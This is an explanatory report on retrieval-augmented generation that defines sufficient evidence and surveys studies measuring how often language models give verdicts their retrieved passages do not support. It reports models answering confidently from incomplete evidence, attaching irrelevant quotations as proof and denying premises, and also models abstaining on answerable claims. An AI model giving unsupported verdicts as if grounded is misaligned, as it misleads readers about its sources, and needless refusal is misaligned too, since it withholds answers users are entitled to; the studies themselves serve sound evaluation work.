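# When language models answer from incomplete retrieved evidence, and whether searching again helps

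## What does it mean for retrieved evidence to be sufficient?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question or judges a claim with the help of passages that a search step has placed in its input. The passages may come from an encyclopaedia, a company's own documents or the open web. Developers use RAG because a model's parametric knowledge, what it learned in training and can state without retrieved passages, ends at a certain date and covers no private documents. RAG also lets readers check an answer against the passages behind it.

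Search often returns passages that are on topic but lack the fact needed to answer the question. A model that answers anyway is guessing or relying on memory, but the passages shown with its answer make it look well supported. Developers therefore need a way to tell when a set of passages is sufficient. Researchers in question answering and automated fact-checking have each defined sufficient evidence. They agree that the passages must contain everything needed for a definite answer or verdict, but agree less on how much a reader may add to what the passages say.

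### From claim to verdict

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) explains its experiment on fact-checking systems with a made-up example, which nobody can solve from memory. The claim is "The founder of Acme was born in France". Three passages bear on it: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France.

To check this claim, a RAG system starts with a query, which in the simplest case is the claim itself. The search step compares the query with every passage in the store by shared words, similarity of meaning or both, and returns a ranked list of candidates. The system then selects passages from this list for the evidence packet, the set that the model may read. The model reads the claim and the packet and returns a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues allowed up to 40 candidates per search and a packet of at most eight passages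 and 16,000 characters. For question answering, *Covering the Unseen* (2026) gives 200 candidates and five selected passages as typical sizes.

This procedure does not signal when the search has failed. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a web cache reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page, but a search by meaning always returns its top passages, even when the answer is not in its index. If the store held no passage about Alder, the system would still fill the packet with passages about other subjects.

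Even when search ranks the right passages highly, the answer may not reach the model. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 7,739 cases in which search had placed all the necessary passages in its top five results. In 27% of them, the system lost the answer when fitting the text into the space available for the model. Sufficiency therefore depends on the text the model receives, and a record of what the search found can be misleading.

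Whether retrieved evidence is sufficient also has to be judged separately from what the model remembers from training (its parametric knowledge). In an experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model without any passages correctly answered that the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers. When given retrieved passages that lacked this fact and told to answer only from them, the same model returned "Not enough information". When given three true passages on other subjects, the model abstained in all 147 runs, meaning it declined to answer or returned "not enough information", although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages. Judged only by the passages, abstaining was correct every time, though a user might find it unhelpful.

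### The three verdicts

The usual verdict labels come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims written from Wikipedia sentences. A second group of annotators, who did not know which sentence a claim came from, labelled each one "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For the first two labels, they also had to select the sentences that settled the claim, which later researchers use as reference evidence. Under the guideline, they had to imagine having "only the selected sentences" and consider whether these gave strong reason to believe the claim true or false. They could apply common sense but not their own world knowledge. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting.

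"Not enough information" describes a claim together with a body of evidence. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) formally define the label to mean that an evidence set *E* does not establish whether a claim *c* is true. The Acme claim is "supported" when the packet contains all three passages, but the proper verdict becomes "not enough information" when it contains only the passage on who founded Acme, even though the claim and Mira's birthplace are the same.

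The FEVER annotators used "not enough information" for claims that no amount of text in Wikipedia could settle, whereas a RAG system can only judge its own packet. This difference affects scoring. Suppose a dataset labels the Acme claim "supported", but the search misses a passage needed to settle it. A system that answers "not enough information" has judged its packet correctly but is marked wrong, while a system that guesses "supported" is marked right. Such a guess is a speculative verdict, meaning a decisive verdict ("supported" or "refuted") that the packet does not settle, whether or not it happens to be true. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a speculative verdict that happens to be true from a correct verdict that the packet does settle.

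Supporting a claim usually takes more evidence than refuting it. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset by Aly, Guo and colleagues that adds tables to the evidence, annotators had to verify every piece of information in a claim before marking it "supported", but could mark it "refuted" once the evidence contradicted one part. If a claim lists a film's writer, its source story and the pen names of that story's author, one wrong name is enough to refute it. Refuting the Acme claim, however, takes all three passages, because they form a single chain. If Alder were in Belgium, a checker would still have to know that Mira founded the company and was born in Alder.

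Whether retrieved evidence is sufficient depends on the standard of proof. The claim "Shakira is Canadian" receives different labels in the two datasets when the evidence is a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues advised "not enough information", since people can hold two citizenships and the sentence doesn't rule out a Canadian one. Aly and colleagues considered that label unnatural. They told annotators to ask, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?", and to mark the claim "refuted" if so. Both rules are defensible, so a system can appear too cautious or too bold merely because its designers and the annotators chose different standards.

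Sources may disagree about claims from public life. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos collected 4,568 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined for *AVeriTeC* (2023), and added a fourth label for conflicting evidence and for claims that are technically true but leave out important context. They also tested whether the evidence was sufficient. One annotator read the published fact-check, gathered evidence as questions and answers, and gave a verdict. Another annotator, who saw only the claim and this evidence, also gave a verdict. Where the two differed, new annotators repeated the work, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded claims on which the verdicts still differed. About a quarter of the claims needed the second round. Someone who already knows the outcome can easily think a set of evidence is complete when a fresh reader would reach a different verdict from it.

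### A definition without an answer key

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency for question answering. A question *Q* paired with a context *C*, the paper's term for the packet, has sufficient context if and only if some answer *A′* is plausible for *Q* given the information in *C*. "Plausible" means that *A′* could be an answer to this question, so a question about a birthplace calls for a location. More loosely, the context must contain everything necessary for a definitive answer. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

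Taken literally, the formal definition counts too much evidence as sufficient, since a vague passage can make several answers plausible. Joren and colleagues narrow it with three remarks.

Multi-hop questions require a reader to combine facts from several passages. The context is sufficient only if it also contains the connections between those facts. For example, with only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York, the reader can't tell where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

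Another covers ambiguous questions, for which the context must distinguish the possible readings and answer the question once the reading is clear. For "What sport does Mia play?", a context might describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This context is sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia. The boundary is not always this clear. The same paper classes the question of who is married to a cast member of *King of the Mountain* as insufficient, because the context names many cast members and nothing indicates which one the questioner means.

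A context is ambiguous when the question is clear but the evidence allows more than one answer. For example, a reader who is asked what country Ali lives in and learns only that "Ali lives in Paris" cannot rule out Paris, Texas. If the reader also learns from the context that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, the context becomes sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to Marseille. Joren and colleagues call the conclusion that Ali lives in France "almost certain". Their definition therefore accepts ordinary inference and does not require logical proof, so it is closer to the FEVEROUS rule on Shakira than to the FEVER one.

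An assessor can judge sufficiency without knowing the correct answer, by reading the question and the context and checking whether they yield an answer. The human annotators who labelled 115 pairs for the study did this without seeing the reference answers. A system in use has no answer key, so a test that needed one would work only on benchmarks. Not needing the answer also makes it possible to build an automatic sufficiency judge, which is a model or rule that decides whether the context is enough.

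A context can count as sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, discuss the question of how many food allergens require labelling in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame was added in 2023. If the search returns an older, undated page that lists eight, the context is sufficient because the page gives a definite answer of the right kind, but that answer is wrong. If the page were dated, a careful reader could object that it doesn't establish the current number. A check for sufficiency can catch a missing fact, but it offers little protection against an outdated or mistaken source.

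### Relevance, entailment and truth

Relevance, which concerns the subject of a passage, is easy to confuse with sufficiency. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is named after. (The question assumes the story of the room is true.) A passage that explains what a 404 error is, and how mistyped addresses cause it, is highly relevant but does not help answer the question. Such a passage is near-miss evidence, meaning that it is on the right subject but lacks the one necessary fact. A passage that places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient.

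Testing for entailment requires an existing answer and checks whether the context establishes it, whereas a context is sufficient if it establishes any answer to the question. A context that entails a given answer is therefore always sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail that answer. For example, if two people share a name and the reference answer is about one of them, a context that describes the other can answer the question as worded without entailing the reference answer.

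The two ideas are closer in fact-checking, because the claim fixes in advance what the evidence has to establish. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) defines the three labels for a proposed answer roughly as follows. Evidence supports an answer if it entails the answer's central content, and refutes it if it contradicts at least one central point. Everything else is insufficient, including evidence with a missing link, a passage that names the right people without the required relation, and a conflict that the evidence does not resolve. This agrees with the definition for questions if the claim is turned into a yes-or-no question. "Was the founder of Acme born in France?" has two plausible answers, and the packet is sufficient when it establishes one of them.

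Whether a claim is true depends on the world, not on the packet, so a true claim can have insufficient evidence. In the example, the Acme claim is true even when the packet holds only the passage on who founded the company. A context can also be sufficient and still lead to a false answer, as with the outdated allergen page.

### Two passages out of three

The Acme example shows what happens when a packet is nearly complete.

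| Missing passage | What the packet establishes | What remains open | Proper verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Acme's founder was born in a French city | Nothing | Supported |
| Mira founded Acme | Mira was born in France | Who founded Acme | Not enough information |
| Mira was born in Alder | Mira founded Acme, and Alder is in France | Where Mira was born | Not enough information |
| Alder is a city in France | Acme's founder was born in Alder | Which country Alder is in | Not enough information |

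Every incomplete packet in the table contains two true and necessary passages, and a reader can guess the missing fact from the claim. Without the passage on the founding of Acme, the claim is about a founder and the packet is about one named person, so a reader can easily assume that this person is the founder. Without the passage on Mira's birth, the packet still mentions Acme, its founder and France, so most of the claim's words are present and only the relation between Mira and Alder is absent. Nothing in the text shows that a passage is missing, so the reader has to work out what the claim requires and look for each part.

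The last row is the hardest to judge when the names are real. If Mira had been born in Lyon, few readers would notice that the packet does not give the country, but the FEVER rules would still require evidence for it. One claim in that dataset places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the United States. One Wikipedia passage puts the riots in Los Angeles County, and the annotated evidence includes a second passage to show that this county is the most populous, although many Americans would know it. Joren and colleagues are more permissive about what a model should do. Ideally, in their account, the model answers correctly if the context is enough when combined with its parametric knowledge. That is often sensible for an ordinary user. The stricter rule is better for a fact-checker, who must show where a verdict came from and so needs the retrieved evidence to support all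 of it.

A checker also goes wrong by assessing passages one at a time. Qiu and colleagues call sufficiency a "set-level property". If a system scores each passage separately and relies on the highest score, one passage that looks supportive can decide the verdict even when a link in the evidence is missing. If it averages the scores, neutral passages can outweigh a decisive refutation. None of the Acme passages supports the claim alone, so a strict assessor who looked at each in isolation would reject even the complete packet.

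Sufficiency does not depend on the number of passages. One sentence that called Mira the French-born founder of Acme would support the claim as well as all three passages do. But when the facts are scattered, the last one may be hard to find. The only content word that the passage on Alder shares with the claim is the country's name, so a search that uses the claim as its query may rank that passage low. A more precise query has to name Alder, and the system can get that name only from the passage on Mira's birth.

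### Responses to a gap

A system that recognises a gap can respond properly by abstaining, saying what is missing, or searching again. In the last row of the table, the missing fact is the country in which Alder lies, so the system could search for "Which country is Alder in?". Joren and colleagues recommend that a model without enough information abstain, ask for more, or do both, although the models in their study often gave wrong answers instead. Chen and colleagues add that a system can widen the search from a fixed store to the live web.

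Naming the missing fact is more useful than reporting only "not enough information", because the reader then knows what to look up and the search system has most of its next query. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* gives the example of a request for the specifications of the server used in "Project X". The project's documents may contain only a server ID. A system that searches once can return a partial answer or report that it found nothing, whereas one that can search again uses the ID to find the specifications in another database.

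Searching again requires a search controller, the part of a system that chooses the next query and decides when to stop. A model confined to its packet has only the other two responses, abstaining and saying what is missing. The verdict model in Pavlíček and colleagues' system is in this position because it reads the packet after all searching has ended.

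## How often do models give verdicts that their evidence does not support?

Models often give a definite answer when the evidence they are given is insufficient to support one. In studies that measure this directly, they did so in 7% to 87% of such cases. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tests, and some from differences between the models.

### Why accuracy hides speculative verdicts

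A verdict given without sufficient evidence still counts as correct if it happens to be true, so a system can raise its score by guessing. Suppose a system checks 100 claims, all of which the dataset labels "supported" or "refuted", and its search finds sufficient evidence for 60. A model that gives the right verdict on those 60 and abstains on the other 40 scores 60%. A model that also gets those 60 right but guesses on the other 40 scores 80% if half of its guesses are right. It ranks higher, although the evidence it retrieved is insufficient for 40 of its verdicts.

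Real models can do better than a coin toss because they retain information from training. That information makes their verdicts more accurate, but not better supported by the retrieved evidence.

A low score is also hard to interpret. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests models on long documents with charts and other visual evidence. When the search missed a page they needed, GPT-6 Astra and several Claude models scored 35 to 39 points lower than when they were given the correct pages. When the search found every page they needed, they scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower. These strong recent models clearly depended on the missing page, but a model loses the same points whether it abstains or invents a figure, so the result does not show how often they speculated.

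To count speculative verdicts, researchers need to know which packets are insufficient. They can have a judge sort the packets, remove the evidence themselves, or ask about facts that are newer than the documents.

### Models of 2024 on insufficient context

Joren and colleagues tested several models from 2024 on questions from three datasets. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time, HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, and Musique joins two to four simple questions into one. An automatic judge, which agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases, assessed whether the context given with each question was sufficient to answer it. The judge found the context sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only 44.6% of the Musique questions.

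The models abstained less when they had passages to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and on 52% with it. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of context may make a model more confident.

That may be so, but these figures cover all questions, including those that retrieval made answerable, where a model should stop abstaining. Gemini's 100% abstention rate appears in the FreshQA results, where a model without search has good reason to decline. If its 18.6% rate is also from FreshQA, Gemini abstained almost as often as it should have, since 22.6% of the contexts there were insufficient, though it may have abstained on the wrong questions.

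Results for insufficient contexts alone are more informative. Of the 115 human-labelled cases, 52 had insufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 50% of these, answered 40.4% wrongly and got 9.6% right. GPT-4o abstained on 61.5%, answered 15.4% wrongly and got 23.1% right. Joren and colleagues count only the wrong answers as hallucinations, but the right ones were speculative too, so the rate of speculative answers is 50% for Gemini and 38.5% for GPT-4o. With only 52 cases, each one changes these rates by about two percentage points.

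Joren and colleagues found that, on the three larger datasets, the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when they lacked sufficient context. On Musique, GPT-4o answered 61.4% correctly, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B answered 10.1%.

### How a model can be right without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues sorted these right answers into eight categories. Chance explains some of the answers. A guesser has an even chance on a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, and a question about which of two bands has more members is not much harder. When a question is ambiguous, such as one about the spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain*, the model may happen to choose the reading the questioner intended.

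In other cases the model fills a gap in the context. One question is who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes this as a video game and names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but doesn't connect the game to the character. A model can infer the connection from the title. Another question is which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the actresses without their roles, so the model must have learned the role in training. Sometimes the model can answer the whole question from training, without any context.

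In the last two categories, the context may have been sufficient after all. One covers questions that take many steps, such as counting the cyclists who won all three women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year. The context lists events and winners, which a patient reader could cross-reference. The other covers mistakes by the sufficiency judge or by the model that marked the answers. The 35–62% figure therefore overstates how often models were right when the evidence was really insufficient.

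Joren and colleagues believe that knowledge from training explains most of the right answers. Yet many right answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without any passages. A model can evidently combine a fact from an incomplete context with one it remembers, and the resulting answer is still speculative, even when it is useful.

Models were right much less often on the 52 human-labelled cases, where five models gave correct answers 8–23% of the time. Joren and colleagues deliberately made that set difficult, with contexts that often mention the person or thing in the question but do not contain the answer. The human labels also avoid the automatic judge's errors.

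### Taking the evidence away

The Acme example comes from the group that wrote *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, they took 300 AVeriTeC claims and deliberately replaced the evidence for each with a packet, usually of eight passages, taken from evidence that annotators had written for other claims. They told the models to use only the packet and not to fill gaps from memory, so the expected verdict was "not enough information".

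The smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, has about nine billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. It still gave a decisive verdict on 43 claims (14%), while the 27-billion-parameter version did so on 21 (7%). Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure they call a Tribunal, in which some models propose quotations for or against the claim, another model audits the quotations, and ordinary code derives the verdict. The Tribunal gave a decisive verdict on 38 claims when the 9B model filled every role and on 25 when the 27B model was the auditor.

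Between 63% and 81% of the decisive verdicts in these four set-ups matched the reference label. The sample contained 105 supported and 105 refuted claims, so choosing between those two verdicts at random would match the label on about 35% of claims. The models clearly did better than that. They may have remembered the claims, which came from published fact-checks, or a passage written for another claim may have happened to help, so Pavlíček and colleagues do not treat every decisive verdict here as an error.

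Some of the verdicts could not be excused in this way. For the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", the packet included a passage from an unrelated news story that traced a statement to a prank website called React 365. The passage and the claim share only the number 365. The 9B Tribunal judged the claim refuted because its source was a prank website, and attached a genuine quotation as proof. Both single models abstained on this packet.

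This test is easier than one with near-miss evidence, where a packet contains most of a chain of evidence but lacks one link. Pavlíček and colleagues chose passages that shared words with the claim, so the subjects were related. But they took at most one passage from any group of related claims and excluded passages whose own claim closely resembled the one being tested, so their packets rarely contained near misses. The 7% and 14% rates therefore probably understate how often the same models would give unsupported verdicts on near-miss evidence.

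### Questions newer than the documents

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models with evidence much closer to a near miss. The store contained the wiki for the video game *Minecraft* as it stood on 31 March 2025. They asked 300 questions about facts from pages that players created later, and 700 questions that the older pages could answer. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The search returned pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper.

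Thakur and colleagues gave credit only when a model acknowledged that it lacked the information. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points, when the correct figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues call this kind of response a premise denial. The older pages cannot justify it, because an item missing from them may have been added to the game later.

With one search that returned five passages, the models abstained correctly on 56.4% of the unanswerable questions on average. They denied the premise on 13.8%, and on most of the remaining 30% they attempted an answer. Qwen3-Next 80B did worst, with 13% correct abstention, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 87.7% with its thinking mode off. (In thinking mode a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.)

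Without retrieval, the average was only 17.1%. Retrieval therefore increased abstention in these models, whereas it reduced abstention in the study by Joren and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Joren and colleagues reported abstention over all questions, many of which retrieval had made answerable, while Thakur and colleagues looked only at questions that remained unanswerable. The wording of the questions may also matter. Thakur and colleagues removed questions with words such as "new" or "recently", so a model had little reason to suspect that copper horse armor was a later addition unless it was given a page listing four other kinds.

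Luck played a much smaller part here, because the facts were too new for the models to have learned them. When the models answered the same questions without retrieval, no model family scored above 27% on those it attempted. Thakur and colleagues attribute the correct answers to guesses based on the game's older rules. The much higher figure of 63–81% for the AVeriTeC claims is consistent with the models remembering some of them.

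Larger models answered the answerable questions more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

### Unanswerable questions without a search

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of problems, testing 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer, and others rested on a false premise or concerned events after the model's training. The category closest to an insufficient packet is "underspecified context", where the question could be answered if the accompanying text gave more information. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of these cases by deleting the background from mathematics problems and keeping only the final question.

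Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average. In one family of open models, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant improved abstention for most categories of question but reduced it for those with underspecified context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of this kind.

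They also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the same models before that training. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Their reasoning often included uncertainty that was missing from their final answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares six such pairs and also finds that the reasoning versions are worse at abstaining.

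In the *Minecraft* test without retrieval, thinking mode significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and increased it in none. This result may not carry over to RAG, because the effect varied when models were given retrieved passages. Turning thinking on raised correct abstention from 35% to 63.4% in Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 36% to 15.6% in Qwen3.5 27B.

### Complete fact-checking systems

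In the tests above, researchers controlled the evidence or the questions, but the 2025 AVeriTeC competition required systems to find evidence for 1,000 real claims and give a verdict on each. Seven teams built systems, using models small enough to run on a single graphics card. On claims labelled "not enough evidence", the best team scored 0.10, the average was 0.03, and four teams scored zero (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*).

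A verdict earned credit only if the system had also retrieved more than half of the facts in the reference evidence, so a system that retrieved something else and correctly abstained got nothing. The scores therefore don't show that the systems speculated on 90% or more of these claims. Under the same rule, the winning team scored only 0.40 on refuted claims. The competition also gave teams little reason to abstain, since only 4.2% of the claims carried this label and 71.9% were refuted. Some teams left the label out.

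A human check of the retrieved evidence comes closer to measuring speculative verdicts. Members of the participating teams and two volunteers read a sample of the evidence the systems had found and gave their own verdicts. Where these readers considered the evidence insufficient, the systems had answered "refuted" in 40.5% of cases, "supported" in 29.7%, and "not enough evidence" in only 24.3%. This is direct evidence of speculation, but the percentages imply about 37 such cases, and Akhtar and colleagues advise caution.

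### Unsupported statements in summaries

For the newest commercial models, rates are easier to find for summaries than for verdicts. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) quotes a leaderboard from the RAG company Vectara, as it stood on 22 October 2026, that measures how often models add content the source text does not support. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had 7%.

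These figures measure errors in summaries, not how often models give speculative verdicts. A model that summarises an article has the whole source and no question to answer, so it never has to decide whether the evidence is enough. It can also avoid an error by leaving a detail out. The scoring is automatic, and Vectara's own paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, acknowledges limitations in current detection methods. Still, the comparison suggests that newer models are not consistently better at keeping to a source.

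Hobbs and Hinson's own experiment is closer to fact-checking. They used 29,320 claims, each paired with a document and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. Two commercial models built for this yes-or-no decision each accepted about 33% of the unsupported claims and rejected about 11% of the supported ones. The test groups claims that the document contradicts with claims that it leaves open, so only some of the wrongly accepted claims involve speculation.

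### Differences between tests and between models

Four of the results can be compared by the share of cases with insufficient evidence in which the model gave a definite answer, right or wrong.

| Study | Insufficient evidence | What counts as a definite answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlíček and colleagues, single models | Passages written for other claims | "Supported" or "refuted" | 7–14% |
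| Joren and colleagues, human-labelled cases | Difficult contexts on related subjects | Any answer to the question | 27–50% |
| Akhtar and colleagues, human check | Whatever the systems retrieved | "Supported" or "refuted" | 70% |
| Thakur and colleagues, one search | Older pages on similar subjects | An attempted answer or a premise denial | 12–87% |

With its reasoning switched off, Qwen 3.5 27B gave a definite answer in 7% of cases in the test by Pavlíček and colleagues and in 64% of cases in the *Minecraft* test. Pavlíček and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model, which is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The tests differ in more important ways. The *Minecraft* passages were closer to the question, and the model was free to use its own knowledge. Pavlíček and colleagues prohibited that and offered "not enough information" as one of four verdicts, so abstaining was an obvious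 option. Thakur and colleagues also counted premise denials as failures, and the Qwen3.5 models produced many of them. We cannot tell from these two experiments how much each difference contributed.

All models in a single test get the same questions and scoring, so differences in their results are due to the models and their settings. With thinking turned off, Gemma 4 31B gave a definite answer to 17% of the unanswerable questions in the *Minecraft* test, compared with 64% for Qwen3.5 27B. That gap is too large to be due to chance. A buyer could reasonably use it to choose between the two for similar work, but not to predict how often either would give unsupported answers about legal or medical documents.

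None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra or the Claude models of late 2026. Thakur and colleagues tested some fairly recent commercial models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which correctly abstained on 70.3% and 71.3% of the unanswerable questions. There is no clear trend with model size or release date, so the strongest current models may still give verdicts that their evidence does not support.

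### Abstaining when the evidence is sufficient

A system that always returned "not enough information" would score 0% in every row of the table and be useless. The rate of speculative verdicts therefore has to be read together with how often a system abstains when the evidence is sufficient.

Pavlíček and colleagues measured both errors on the same 300 claims. When the evidence was missing, the 27B model speculated half as often as the 9B model. But when the annotated evidence was present, it returned "not enough information" on 59 of the 105 supported claims and gave the right verdict on only 44, compared with 72 for the 9B model. Its decisive verdicts were slightly more reliable (81% correct against 75%), but it was right on fewer of the 300 claims, 156 against 186. The larger model was more reluctant to decide overall, and showed little sign of better distinguishing sufficient packets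 from insufficient ones. The researchers had developed the prompt with the 9B model, which may have put the larger one at a disadvantage.

Some of these abstentions are defensible. One claim named two men who went to prison for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The annotators and the 9B model accepted the claim, while the 27B model abstained because nothing linked the two men to the attack. As with the claim about Shakira's nationality, the disagreement is about the standard of proof. Under a strict standard, the 27B model was right to abstain, although its answer counts as an error under the dataset's labels.

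The *Minecraft* results show that a model can usually abstain when it should and still attempt nearly all the answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking had the highest rate of correct abstention, 87.7%, but attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly 83.3% of the time and attempted 95.7% of the answerable questions. Not every refusal of an answerable question was a mistake, since the search failed to return the intended passage for 9% of them.

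Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often. Trust-Align 3B, a small Qwen model trained this way, had a correct abstention rate of 89.3%, up from 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models they tested seldom abstained without good reason, so not all language models have this problem.

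Which error matters more depends on the use. A speculative verdict can put a false statement into print with a source attached. But Hobbs and Hinson point out that each true statement a checker wrongly flags takes up an expert's time, and that people who see too many false alarms learn to ignore the checker.

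## Why do models take incomplete evidence for sufficient?

A model may give a definite answer from incomplete evidence because it supplies the missing fact from memory, accepts text on the right subject as proof, or treats the lack of a record as proof that something did not happen. Its training may also have favoured guessing over abstaining. Each of these four explanations has some experimental support, but the experiments rarely rule out the other three.

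### Memory fills the gap

A model can fill a gap in the evidence with a fact it learned in training, such as which country Lyon is in. The verdict may then be true, but a reader cannot find that fact in the passages.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, devised a test of how much a verdict depends on the evidence cited for it. They call it Fact-Ablated Evaluation ("ablated" means removed), and it works as follows:

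1. The model reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences it relied on.
2. The tester deletes those sentences and asks about the same claim again.
3. The model returns a new verdict with new citations, and the tester deletes those sentences too.
4. The tester repeats this until there have been four rounds of deletion.

Deng and colleagues used only claims that their datasets label "supported" or "refuted". A model that relies on the text should classify these claims correctly when it has the evidence and answer "not enough information" when the evidence is removed. Accuracy still measures agreement with the original label, so a steep fall in accuracy is the desired result.

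Deng and colleagues describe a failure in which a model keeps its verdict on a claim after the sentence that established it is removed from the text. The model then cites another sentence that does not establish the claim, or cites nothing. One of the claims was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, which the first sentence of the text established.

To measure the first reaction, they divide the accuracy after one removal, *a*₁, by the initial accuracy, *a*₀. The result is *g*₁, the share of accuracy that survives. Immediate sensitivity is the share that disappears:

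IS = 1 − *g*₁ = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀

On FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B had an initial accuracy of 83.08% and an immediate sensitivity of 43.79%, so it kept 56.21% of its accuracy after losing every sentence it had cited. This means it still gave the original label for about 46.7% of all the claims (0.5621 × 83.08%). The same arithmetic gives the figures for the other models and for the fourth removal.

| Model | Accuracy with the full text | After one removal | After four removals |
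|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the unchanged verdicts largely to parametric knowledge, but they acknowledge that the remaining text may still contain evidence. Annotators usually mark enough sentences to settle a claim, not every sentence that could. The test also deletes the sentences the model cited, which may not be the ones it needed. Llama cited only 69.4% of the sentences that annotators had marked, so about three in ten were still there after the first removal. Where evidence remained, the model may have been right to keep its verdict.

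The later rounds help separate the effects of memory and leftover evidence. A model's memory stays the same while the text shrinks, so memory alone cannot explain why Gemini fell from 20.1% to 1.3%. Leftover evidence probably accounts for much of its first-round figure. Llama's 26.7% after four removals is harder to explain that way. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims checked against research abstracts, Llama fell to about 5.6% after four rounds. This fits the memory explanation, since a model is more likely to have learned facts from Wikipedia than the results of individual studies. Another possible explanation is that Wikipedia articles repeat themselves more than abstracts do.

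Deng and colleagues also recorded the Llama model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its processing at a given point, just before it began to answer. They recorded it with the full text, after each removal, and with no text and an instruction to use general knowledge. On three of four datasets, removing evidence moved the hidden state increasingly in the direction of the general-knowledge state. The change was small on SciFact, where alignment rose from 0.427 to 0.456 (1 means exactly the same direction). The result was unclear on the fourth dataset, which covers climate claims.

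Some of this drift may occur simply because the input gets shorter. The general-knowledge prompt contains no document, so deleting sentences makes any input more like that prompt. But this is unlikely to be the whole cause, because a version of Llama that Deng and colleagues had retrained to abstain without evidence, using a method called REAL, drifted less when its evidence was removed.

A model's memory can also override complete evidence. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called PAVE, which first asks a model about a claim several times without evidence to see whether its answers are correct and consistent. The test then gives the model accurate evidence if it was wrong, or evidence altered to support the wrong verdict if it was right.

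Accurate evidence often failed to correct wrong verdicts from the seven models tested. It corrected 25–44% of the wrong verdicts that a model had given consistently and 27–67% of those it had given inconsistently. For every model, the correction rate was higher for the inconsistent verdicts.

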